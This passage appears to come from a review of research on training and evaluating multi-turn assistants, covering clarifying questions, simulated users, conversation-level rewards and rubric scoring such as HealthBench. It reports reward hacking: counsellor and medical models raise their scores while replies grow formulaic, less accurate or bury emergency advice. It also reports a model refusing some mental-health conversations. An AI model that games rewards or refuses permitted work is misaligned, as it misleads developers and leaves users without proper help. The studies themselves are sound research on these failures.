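Follow-up questions became rarer, but acknowledgements became more common, and clarification was so rare both before and after preference training that the change means little. So in this model, the training harmed the timing of these behaviours more than their frequency. Shaikh and colleagues also checked a family of Llama models trained on human feedback, including the data from Bai and colleagues. In those models, the three behaviours became 12% less frequent on average after DPO, and agreement with people fell by 42.5%.

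The preference data give a plausible reason. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral on UltraFeedback, in which 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count is crude, since it includes polite closing questions. GPT-4 chose the preferred replies, so the figures don't show that human raters dislike questions. But many assistants have learned from preferences like these. More recent judges may have a similar weakness, since the LLM judges in the RankJudge test described earlier were worst at catching an assistant that guessed when it should have asked.

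Telling a model to ask more questions does not ensure that it asks them when a person would. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, its share of follow-up questions in emotional support conversations rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human level. The timing of its clarifying questions still matched people's no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues changed the labels instead. In their method, which they call double-turn preferences, a rater answers the assistant's clarifying question and sees what the assistant does with the answer before judging it. In the experiment, language models acted as the raters. The requests were short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many with several right answers depending on what the person meant. A reply scored higher the more simulated users it led to the expected answer, and ties went to direct answers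 to discourage needless questions.

They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then had each write six candidate questions per request and learn from a ranking of them. In one version, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences did the ranking. In the other, the ranking depended on the final answers. The table shows F1, which is high when the answers given are correct and few of the expected answers are missing:

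| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences improved the questions in all three models, while the single-turn reward model clearly helped one and made little difference to the others. The comparison isn't quite fair to single-turn preferences, because the double-turn labels also drew on known correct answers to this kind of question, and the reward model was general-purpose. The ranking also compared clarifying questions with each other, so it shows that a single-turn scorer is poor at recognising a useful question, but doesn't directly test whether the scorer prefers guessing to asking.

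Deciding when to ask proved harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time, and its choices matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It did somewhat better at answering directly when its direct answer was correct, with 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. In the football example, this corresponds to a model that has learned to ask better questions but still estimates p poorly.

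### Adding longer conversations to the data

A developer can also keep single-turn comparisons but add earlier conversation before the replies being compared. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test how much this helps. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a test of single requests, and added earlier turns on related topics, for up to eight user messages in all. For example, before asking the assistant to describe the last seconds of a championship game as a commentator, the user asks about famous game-winning plays. An older model, GPT-4, wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every model got the same history.

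Each final request makes sense without the earlier turns, so missing information or a harder task can't explain a worse reply in the long conversation. GPT-4.1 judged the replies in two ways. The fixed comparison sets each reply against GPT-4's reply to the request alone. The self-comparison sets it against the same model's own reply to the request alone, so a model that does equally well in both settings should win 50% of the time.

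| Model | Request alone, against GPT-4 | Long conversation, against GPT-4 | Long conversation, against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
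| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

For nine of the ten models, replies in long conversations lost to the same model's replies to the same requests alone. The two measures differ on how serious this is. GPT-4.1 lost less than one point against the fixed opponent, but its replies in long conversations won only 42% of the time against its standalone replies. Graf and colleagues adjusted the fixed comparison for reply length, but not the self-comparison. If models write more briefly later in a conversation and the judge favours long replies, part of the apparent loss comes from the difference in length. The newest model in the table is GPT-5.2, so the results are weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026.

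For the training experiment, Graf and colleagues started from Olmo 3 7B and its preference data, leaving out the multi-turn part. They added conversations in which the extra user messages either rephrased the final request, as a dissatisfied user might, or asked related questions. Some of these conversations came from models talking to each other. A stronger model wrote the preferred final reply, and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply.

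| Preference data | Request alone, against GPT-4 | Long conversation, against GPT-4 | Long conversation, against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multi-turn conversations | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 added, cut to one turn | 50.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| 10,000 added | 44.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| 20,000 added | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 |

With 20,000 conversations, about 7% of the data, the self-comparison score rose from 35.0 to 44.2. Results on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. Training on similar conversations as examples, without preferences, raised the self-comparison score by up to 12.8 points but lowered results on both kinds of test.

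Some of the gain comes from having more chat data rather than longer context. When Graf and colleagues cut 10,000 of the conversations to a single turn, the score rose to 38.9, about two-thirds of the gain from the full versions. They didn't repeat this check with 20,000, so nobody knows how much of the rise to 44.2 reflects more chat data. The fixed comparison gives better evidence that the earlier turns matter. The one-turn versions improved replies to single requests much more than replies in long conversations, widening the gap from 5.4 to 11.5 points. With 20,000 full conversations, the gap shrank to 1.3. Each score comes from one evaluation run, so small differences may be chance.

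An earlier study, *AIR* (2025), found less benefit. Preference pairs with multi-turn contexts raised the second-turn score on MT-Bench, an older chat test, by only 0.7 and didn't help on single-turn tests. Graf and colleagues say models already score near the top of such older benchmarks, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

The repair is easy because it needs no new raters or training method. A developer can take a request that already has a preferred and a rejected reply, have a model write some earlier messages, and put them before the request. The repair is partial because 44.2 is still below 50, and because both candidate replies share the same history and the comparison ends with the last reply. The assistant practices replying well after a long conversation, but it learns nothing about what its reply will lead to. The benchmark also can't reward a useful clarifying question,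 since the final request never depends on a missing detail.

Li and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differ over as many as five turns. A model played both speakers, and in the worse conversation it received a distorted version of the user's request at every turn. They trained a reward model on 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones, then used it to choose among candidate replies at each of three turns. An LLM judge preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the extra conversations, so it may have favoured its own style. The worse conversations are bad from the first distorted reply onwards. A reward model can learn from them to detect repeated faults, but they contain no examples of a reply that looks worse at first and turns out better.

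## Training on whole conversations

A judge who compares two finished conversations can read the user's answer and the assistant's next reply instead of guessing whether a clarifying question will help. But training takes thousands of these conversations, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. They also need a way to turn one verdict on a whole conversation into feedback on each reply.

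### Comparing finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had one language model teach another a topic, such as the periodic table. The student learns best in a particular way, for example through discussion, but the teacher doesn't know this at the start. In one sample lesson, the teacher keeps lecturing and tells the struggling student, "It's your own fault if you don't understand." In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion, and the student ends up understanding.

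Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, was the judge. Its instructions described a good lesson as one in which the teacher explains things clearly and the student feels free to ask questions. Shani and colleagues used its choices to train teachers in three ways:

- For a single-turn reward, the judge compares two candidate replies at the same point in a lesson, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a scalar score.
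- For a conversation-level reward, the judge compares two finished lessons on the same topic, and the reward model learns to give each finished lesson a scalar score.
- For conversation-level preferences, the judge again compares finished lessons, but the model that learns from its choices takes in two lessons and predicts the chance that the first is better. No lesson has a score of its own. This applies Nash learning, described earlier, to whole conversations.

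Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 lessons from each teacher against lessons from its rivals:

| Comparison | Teachers with 770 million parameters | Teachers with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level reward beats single-turn reward | 55% | 82% |
| Conversation-level preferences beat conversation-level reward | 71% | 86% |

The small teacher did slightly better when trained on judgments of whole lessons than on judgments of single replies, and the larger teacher did much better. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the advantage keeps growing. Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so these figures measure how well each method trained a model to match Gemini Ultra's preferences. Shani and colleagues say that this was the goal of their experiment. They didn't have people judge the lessons or learn from them.

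Shani and colleagues also trained a teacher on estimates of Q, the value of a reply for the rest of the conversation. To get these estimates, they continued the lesson from both candidate replies and had the judge compare the two endings. When a weaker judge compared the teachers, this one won only 48.5% of the time against the one trained with the ordinary single-turn reward, and the teacher trained with the conversation-level reward beat it 59% of the time. They suggest that the estimates went out of date as training changed the teacher.

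### Whether the scalar was to blame

Another of Shani and colleagues' experiments suggests that the 86% in the table may not be evidence against using any single number. A scalar can't represent preferences that run in a cycle, and a model that compares pairs can, but the experiment points to a different explanation for the result.

In that experiment, a language model plays a car dealer whose reward depends on the car's sale price. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate preferences between conversations from those prices, so a scalar described the preferences perfectly. Yet the dealer trained with a pairwise preference model earned an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for the dealer trained with a scalar reward model and 58.4 for one trained directly on the prices.

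Since there were no cycles to represent, the pairwise model's advantage must have come from somewhere else. Shani and colleagues suggest that it may generalise better to new conversations. The same could be true in the teaching experiment, where the scalar reward model learned from an early teacher's lessons and then had to score lessons from a much-changed teacher. Counting the cycles in the judge's verdicts would help to show whether the pairwise model's advantage there came from representing cycles or from generalising better.

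Training on pairwise preferences still gives each reply a number, which is roughly the chance that the lesson will go on to beat one by the current teacher. This number depends on which teacher the lesson is compared against, so a lesson that usually beats the untrained teacher's may beat a well-trained teacher's only half the time.

### Scoring a reply by what might follow

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores single replies after simulating how the conversation might continue. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the function immediately, but also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. An LLM judge that rated the replies for immediate helpfulness preferred the one with the code. When the score included the next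 two exchanges, the reply that asked questions did much better because it led to a correct program.

To score a candidate reply, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The two continue for up to two more exchanges. They repeat this three times from the same reply and average the results:

score of the reply = average of R over the simulated continuations

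R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the result with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. The middle term is a length penalty capped at 1. Interactivity is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user.

For programming, λ was 0.0005. A continuation that produces a working program, takes 1,000 tokens and gets 0.8 for interactivity therefore scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. If the program fails but everything else is the same, the continuation scores 0.3. A reply that leads to two such successes and one such failure gets an average of about 0.97.

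The result is a single score built much like PARADISE's, with penalties subtracted from success. Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves rather than fitting them to callers' satisfaction, as Walker and colleagues did. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, a failed conversation with the top interactivity rating scores the same as a successful one of equal length with the bottom rating.

They used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and the version whose training used fresh simulations of its own replies:

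| | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU against a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, programs | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as an 18.5% improvement in task performance and a 46.3% improvement in interactivity over the model told to ask questions. These are relative figures, and the task scores rose by only 2 to 4 points. Interactivity rose far more, but the training had rewarded it directly. The model was also tested with the same simulated user it had been trained with, GPT-4o-mini.

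Looking ahead seemed to help. On the document task, training on the same kind of reward without simulating how the conversation would continue gave worse results for the document, the length of the conversation and interactivity. The model also asked for clarification more often on a short-story task it had not trained on. It did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also for 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

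The best evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document, such as a blog post, with one of the three assistants. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. Of those who used the trained assistant, 57% gave their document a 9 or 10, compared with 39% for the original. Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% rise in satisfaction. People using the trained assistant also finished 10.4% faster than those using the original and 15.6% faster than those using the one told to ask questions. One participant said that the assistant told to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over."

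These participants judged whole conversations they had taken part in and documents they had wanted to write. But nobody else rated the documents, so part of the improvement may reflect how pleasant the assistant was to work with.

### Training a reward model on longer contrasts

The method in *MUSIC*, described earlier, trains the reward model rather than the assistant. It generates the worse replies from distorted versions of the user's requests, then removes those versions from the conversation, so a user who asks how to store tomatoes might get good advice on growing them. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns to give such a conversation a lower scalar score than one with proper answers.

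Li and colleagues tested the reward model on conversations that began with 1,000 opening messages, using it to pick each reply from two, four or eight candidates. Its lead over the reward model trained without the extra pairs generally grew with the number of candidates, which suggests that it was better at selecting from a larger set.

The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared each pair twice with the order swapped, so a bias towards whichever conversation came first can't explain the result. But Gemini also wrote the training pairs and simulated the user. If people care about something Gemini overlooks, this test wouldn't reveal it.

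RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed right answers, is a more independent check. The reward model's accuracy on it rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, mostly because the model did better on reasoning. But RewardBench consists mainly of single replies, so the result shows that the extra pairs did no harm on this benchmark, but not that the model judges conversations better.

Two comparisons would strengthen the case. The new reward model had more training pairs than the old one, and some of its improvement may come from the added variety. Giving the old model the same number of extra pairs, all differing only in the last reply, would isolate the effect of contrasts longer than one reply. Li and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among replies. Training an assistant against it would be a harder test, because training is much more likely to expose the reward model's weaknesses.

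### Rising rewards and worse conversations

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on longer conversations prevents reward hacking.

Their assistant plays a counsellor, and another language model plays the patient. Each conversation continues from a real one until the counsellor has written up to four replies. A Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, scores each reply in light of the conversation so far. The reward for a conversation with four replies is their average:

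R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

The counsellor produces 16 conversations from the same starting point. Training makes all the replies in a conversation more likely if its reward, R, is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. R is still a single number, an average of turn scores.

There was some reason to expect training on whole conversations to help. In single-turn training, the earlier replies come from a dataset, so a stock phrase may look new every time. When the counsellor continues its own conversation, the reward model can detect that the counsellor has used the phrase before.

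Baldo and colleagues measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6. The counsellor's MindEval score improved at first and then declined while its reward kept rising, so training on several replies at a time had not prevented reward hacking.

The curves closely resembled those from an earlier single-turn run, which Baldo and colleagues describe in more detail. In that run, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, but a counsellor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical. Other faults were more serious. When a man said that meeting his wife for ice cream after her dentist's appointment had made him smile, the counsellor asked what she had been like "on that first date".

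The multi-turn run produced some of the same habits as the single-turn run, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice between two interpretations. The reward model may not have learned to penalize repetition. Access to the earlier replies helps a reward model only if its training preferences include cases where repetition made a reply worse.

### Penalties that change during training

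Baldo and colleagues kept the reward model and added penalties for bad habits as they appeared. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent samples and their scores. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to the list. A second model checks every conversation against the list, which gives the reward

R − 0.5 × (number of different faults found)

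If four replies average 1.1 and the checker finds two faults, the reward falls to 0.1. Each fault counts once per conversation, so the counsellor gets the same penalty for opening one reply with "Okay" as for opening all four that way. The system drops a penalty once no sampled conversation triggers it.

With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high throughout the multi-turn run. In the single-turn run, the final score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, although the reward model's score was lower. Replies that opened with "Okay" spread as before until a penalty explicitly covered them. The largest improvement was in MindEval's rating of whether the counsellor sounds natural and avoids formulaic language, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66 near the end of training.

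GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the MindEval conversations, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models re-rate the conversations from the single-turn runs. Near the end of training, the advantage was 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings, and 0.46 and 0.64 in the other models' ratings. Having psychologists rate a sample would have been a stronger check, particularly since earlier work found that psychiatrists disagree about such replies.

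Repairing the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 training pairs showing the faults they had found to the original 30,000. When they trained the counsellor again, the reward still rose while MindEval scores fell, and the new faults were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a developer couldn't have used that figure to predict how easily an assistant would exploit the reward model.

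The system can't penalise a fault until it appears in several samples, and checking every conversation takes extra computing power. But the penalised reward is still one number, and it produced better conversations than the unpenalised one. The trouble in this experiment came from faults in a fixed score, which averaging over more turns did not remove.

### The simulated user

All four methods depend on a language model that plays the user or student. If this simulator behaves differently from people, the assistant may learn skills that work only on the simulator. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on this research, lists differences that the CollabLLM team noticed between simulated and real users. Real users wrote shorter, more fragmented messages and paid less attention to grammar. They also changed direction unexpectedly and showed more emotion.

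Developers can't simply replace the simulator with recorded conversations. A record shows how someone responded to the answer they got, but not how they would have responded if the assistant had asked a question instead.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model given CollabLLM's role-play instructions, which told it to make vague requests and occasional mistakes. Another had learned to write users' messages from about 270,000 real conversations in WildChat. After each simulated conversation, two LLM judges scored the whole exchange from 0 to 10, and their average was the reward.

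Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as blog posts. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five exchanges, picked the better reply each time and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-play simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
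| WildChat simulator, against role-play simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the role-play simulator over the untrained one, even though training had raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. When Suh and colleagues paired the trained assistant with a new simulator, trained on different real conversations, it scored 73.0, while the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator scored 82.8.

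Better role-play closed part of the gap. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, with LLM judges:

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 60% |
| Role-play after a real opening message, with varied personalities | 61% |
| Trained on WildChat | 68% |

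Using a larger model for the role-play did not help significantly, but a larger WildChat simulator raised the win rate to 75%. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user.

The result for role-play seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study by Wu and colleagues, in which people did prefer the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator. But Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, scored each reply separately and included task success in the reward, while Suh and colleagues based the reward entirely on judges' ratings. An unrealistic simulated user may do less harm when the reward also depends on whether a program works. Training with both simulators under both kinds of reward would test this.

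The human results are also limited because participants chose between single replies, and each conversation mixed replies from two assistants. The study shows that a more realistic simulator led to replies that people preferred in the middle of a conversation, but it didn't measure how satisfied people were after a whole conversation with one assistant, which is what the training was supposed to improve.

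A simulator trained on real messages can also become less reliable as the assistant trains. The assistant's behavior changes, which leads conversations into situations that weren't in the simulator's data. The simulator may then respond unrealistically, and the assistant may learn to exploit those responses. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained only on the next two turns can't learn a strategy that takes ten turns to help. Collecting new conversations with people would keep the simulator up to date, but simulation was supposed to avoid that expense.

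### Crediting one reply for a later outcome

When a conversation goes well, it isn't obvious which replies deserve the credit. Baldo and colleagues credit every reply equally. If a counsellor starts badly and then recovers well enough to finish above average, training encourages the bad start as well. Such mistakes should largely cancel out over many conversations, since those that start badly will usually score lower on average. But the assistant needs many more conversations to learn that a reply was bad than it would if that reply were judged on its own.

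Shani and colleagues train a second model to predict, at each point in the lesson, how likely the teacher is to win the comparison. The credit for a reply is roughly the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of winning is 50% before a reply and 65% after the student responds, the reply gets a credit of 0.15. This assigns credit more precisely if the predictions are accurate.

Wu and colleagues argue that methods like this one learn only which replies tend to occur in successful conversations, while their own simulations show what a reply causes. This criticism seems too strong, because Shani and colleagues' teacher keeps producing new lessons during training and varies its replies partly at random, so the outcomes do carry information about what its replies cause. Simulating continuations from two replies to the same message still compares them more directly, because everything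 before the reply stays the same. But it measures the effect on a simulated user, and only for as long as the simulation runs.

Three simulations per reply are also too few to identify the better reply reliably. Suppose one reply leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With three simulations each, the better reply gets more successes in only 54% of cases. The two tie in 28%, and the worse reply gets more in 18%. More simulations would reduce these errors but require more computation. Simulating two further exchanges three times takes 12 extra messages for each candidate reply, plus the judge's ratings. Simulating ten exchanges three times would take 60 messages.

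Human judgments of whole conversations are expensive for a different reason. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers typically made four comparisons in each conversation. Comparing finished conversations yields only one label per pair, so the same number of conversations would produce about an eighth as many labels. Each label would also take longer, because the rater has to read both conversations to the end.

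## Several measures or one score

Someone who has read a whole conversation can judge whether it was better than another one and also mark where the assistant contradicted itself, ignored a question or got a fact wrong. Developers can use separate measures of these problems to see what to fix, but the measures don't establish which of two assistants is better overall when each does better on some of them.

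### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) proposed ABC-Eval in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Raters mark whether each of the chatbot's messages in a conversation shows a particular behaviour. There are 16 behaviours, including contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said, violating common sense, using a fact correctly and showing empathy. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its messages that show it.

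To test the method, 46 students held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns. After each conversation, the student rated it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including overall quality. Outside raters then judged the same conversations using ABC-Eval, Likert ratings of each turn, Likert ratings of the whole conversation, and pairwise comparisons of whole conversations.

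A second rater repeated the work on 100 conversations. Raters agreed more on most of the ABC-Eval labels than on most of the Likert ratings and comparisons, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Deciding whether a message contains a contradiction is presumably easier than rating its consistency on a five-point scale. The ABC-Eval raters also had to practise on three prepared conversations for each task and pass a test, which may explain some of the agreement.

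Four chatbots make six pairs, so Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six each label could tell apart at the usual 5% significance level, with 32 conversations per chatbot. The table averages these counts over each method's labels:

| Method | Pairs told apart, out of 6 | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| Turn-level Likert | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Conversation-level Likert | 2.3 | 2.8 |
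| Conversation-level comparison | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The 15.2 minutes cover only the ABC-Eval labels that Finch and colleagues kept in the end, while the 3.3 covers all 16. On average, ABC-Eval was no more sensitive than rating every turn from 1 to 5, but it was quicker. Its labels varied widely in sensitivity. The label for factual errors distinguished all six pairs, the one for self-contradictions distinguished five, and the one for contradicting the user distinguished only one. Conversation-level Likert ratings of consistency distinguished two.

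Finch and colleagues also used the outside raters' labels to predict how the students had rated the overall quality of their own conversations. Together, the ABC-Eval labels predicted these ratings better than any other method's labels. Empathy, relevance and consistency all helped predict them, and commonsense errors were among the strongest single predictors. Displays of knowledge predicted quality poorly, whether the chatbot got its facts right or wrong.

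That doesn't make knowledge unimportant. The students were chatting without a set topic and didn't particularly need information, and a false statement that a student didn't notice couldn't lower the rating. Commonsense errors also appeared in 15% to 20% of messages, while one of the chatbots got facts wrong in fewer than 1%. A rare fault can't explain much of the variation in ratings, however serious it is. If a developer fitted weights to these ratings, as PARADISE did with its callers' satisfaction, factual accuracy would get very little weight, which would be dangerous in a medical assistant.

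Finch and colleagues still recommend a conversation-level Likert rating for overall quality, which they consider probably the cheapest and most robust method. They suggest adding ABC-Eval to find particular strengths and weaknesses. But when outside raters scored overall quality with a single Likert rating, their ratings distinguished only one of the six pairs.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

ABC-Eval asks the same questions about every conversation. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a judge checks one by one, can be different for each conversation. The best-known example for conversations is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by a language model, and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation.

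Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the remaining steps, which are to average the scores over all conversations and replace a negative average with 0.

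Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for naming possible causes, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for explaining how to prevent heart disease. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10/20 = 0.5, and so does a reply that does the other three things but never mentions an ambulance.

HealthBench gives the judge the earlier turns, but the grading prompt reproduced in *MEDIC* (2024) has it score only the last reply. A criterion can award points for a clarifying question, but nobody answers the question, so the score, like a single-turn preference, can't reflect what the question would have led to.

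An average over conversations can also hide a model's refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations that concern mental health and tested 20 models on them. The top five scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to separate statistically. One of the five, Claude Opus 5, had refused to answer in 10 conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about a patient's care. Its average was 0.620 with the refusals and 0.631 without them, so a reader could not tell from the leaderboard that it had refused.

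Experts also disagree when they check criteria one by one. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a single criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, this gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of a little under 0.4.

Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. So giving the physicians more information would help, but probably not much, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of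 the variation.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also increasingly use rubrics to train models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using rubrics as the reward when a program can't check the answer, and alongside the program's check when it can.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, usually with a good answer to work from. They tried two ways of turning these criteria into a reward. The first was a weighted sum, in which an essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In the second, the judge read the whole list and gave the reply a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

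In one experiment, they trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when giving its single rating | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
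| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

By this measure, rubrics clearly helped. But HealthBench itself scores replies with rubrics, so the test couldn't show whether the model had become worse in ways that rubrics leave out.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using rubric rewards from a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models then compared its replies with those from before training. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

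A likely reason is that listing what a good reply should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 500 rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The link to the worse replies is a correlation. All the judges were also language models, so ratings from physicians would be a useful check.

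*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding separate criteria into one score. Training with a weighted sum of medical criteria raised a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, and that weren't used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria cover the most important decisions, such as whether the reply makes an emergency referral clear. In one reply, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

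The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how they combined the criteria. When the model had to meet every criterion in a related group to earn that group's points, the second score recovered to 34.9. When the judge gave a single rating based on the whole list, it recovered to 36.7. Shortening the replies by 42% while keeping the weighted sum raised it only to 27.1. The way the criteria were combined mattered, but even the best result was far below the untrained model's 54.1. The experiment covered single replies, with a language model as the judge.

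Any list of criteria may leave out some qualities. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that even a written criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves the judge to decide what counts as appropriate. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still worth keeping because they can pick up qualities that people recognise but would struggle to write down. Their experiments, described earlier, show that these models also introduce their own errors.

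### How several measures become one again

Developers who start with several measures usually combine them into one number. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark that scores consultation, safety and language separately so that clear language can't hide a safety failure. It then averages the three into an overall score, where clear language can hide such a failure. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a spoken assistant trained with rubrics for explicit requirements and preference comparisons for qualities like naturalness. The training converted both kinds of judgment into a scalar reward.

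Choosing the weights involves trading one measure against another, as tests of Meta's chatbot show. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and "love", the predicted chance that a user would react to the reply with a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while love had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. But helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on love rose, and too much weight could produce closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues judged 0.1 a healthy balance, but the data did not require that choice.

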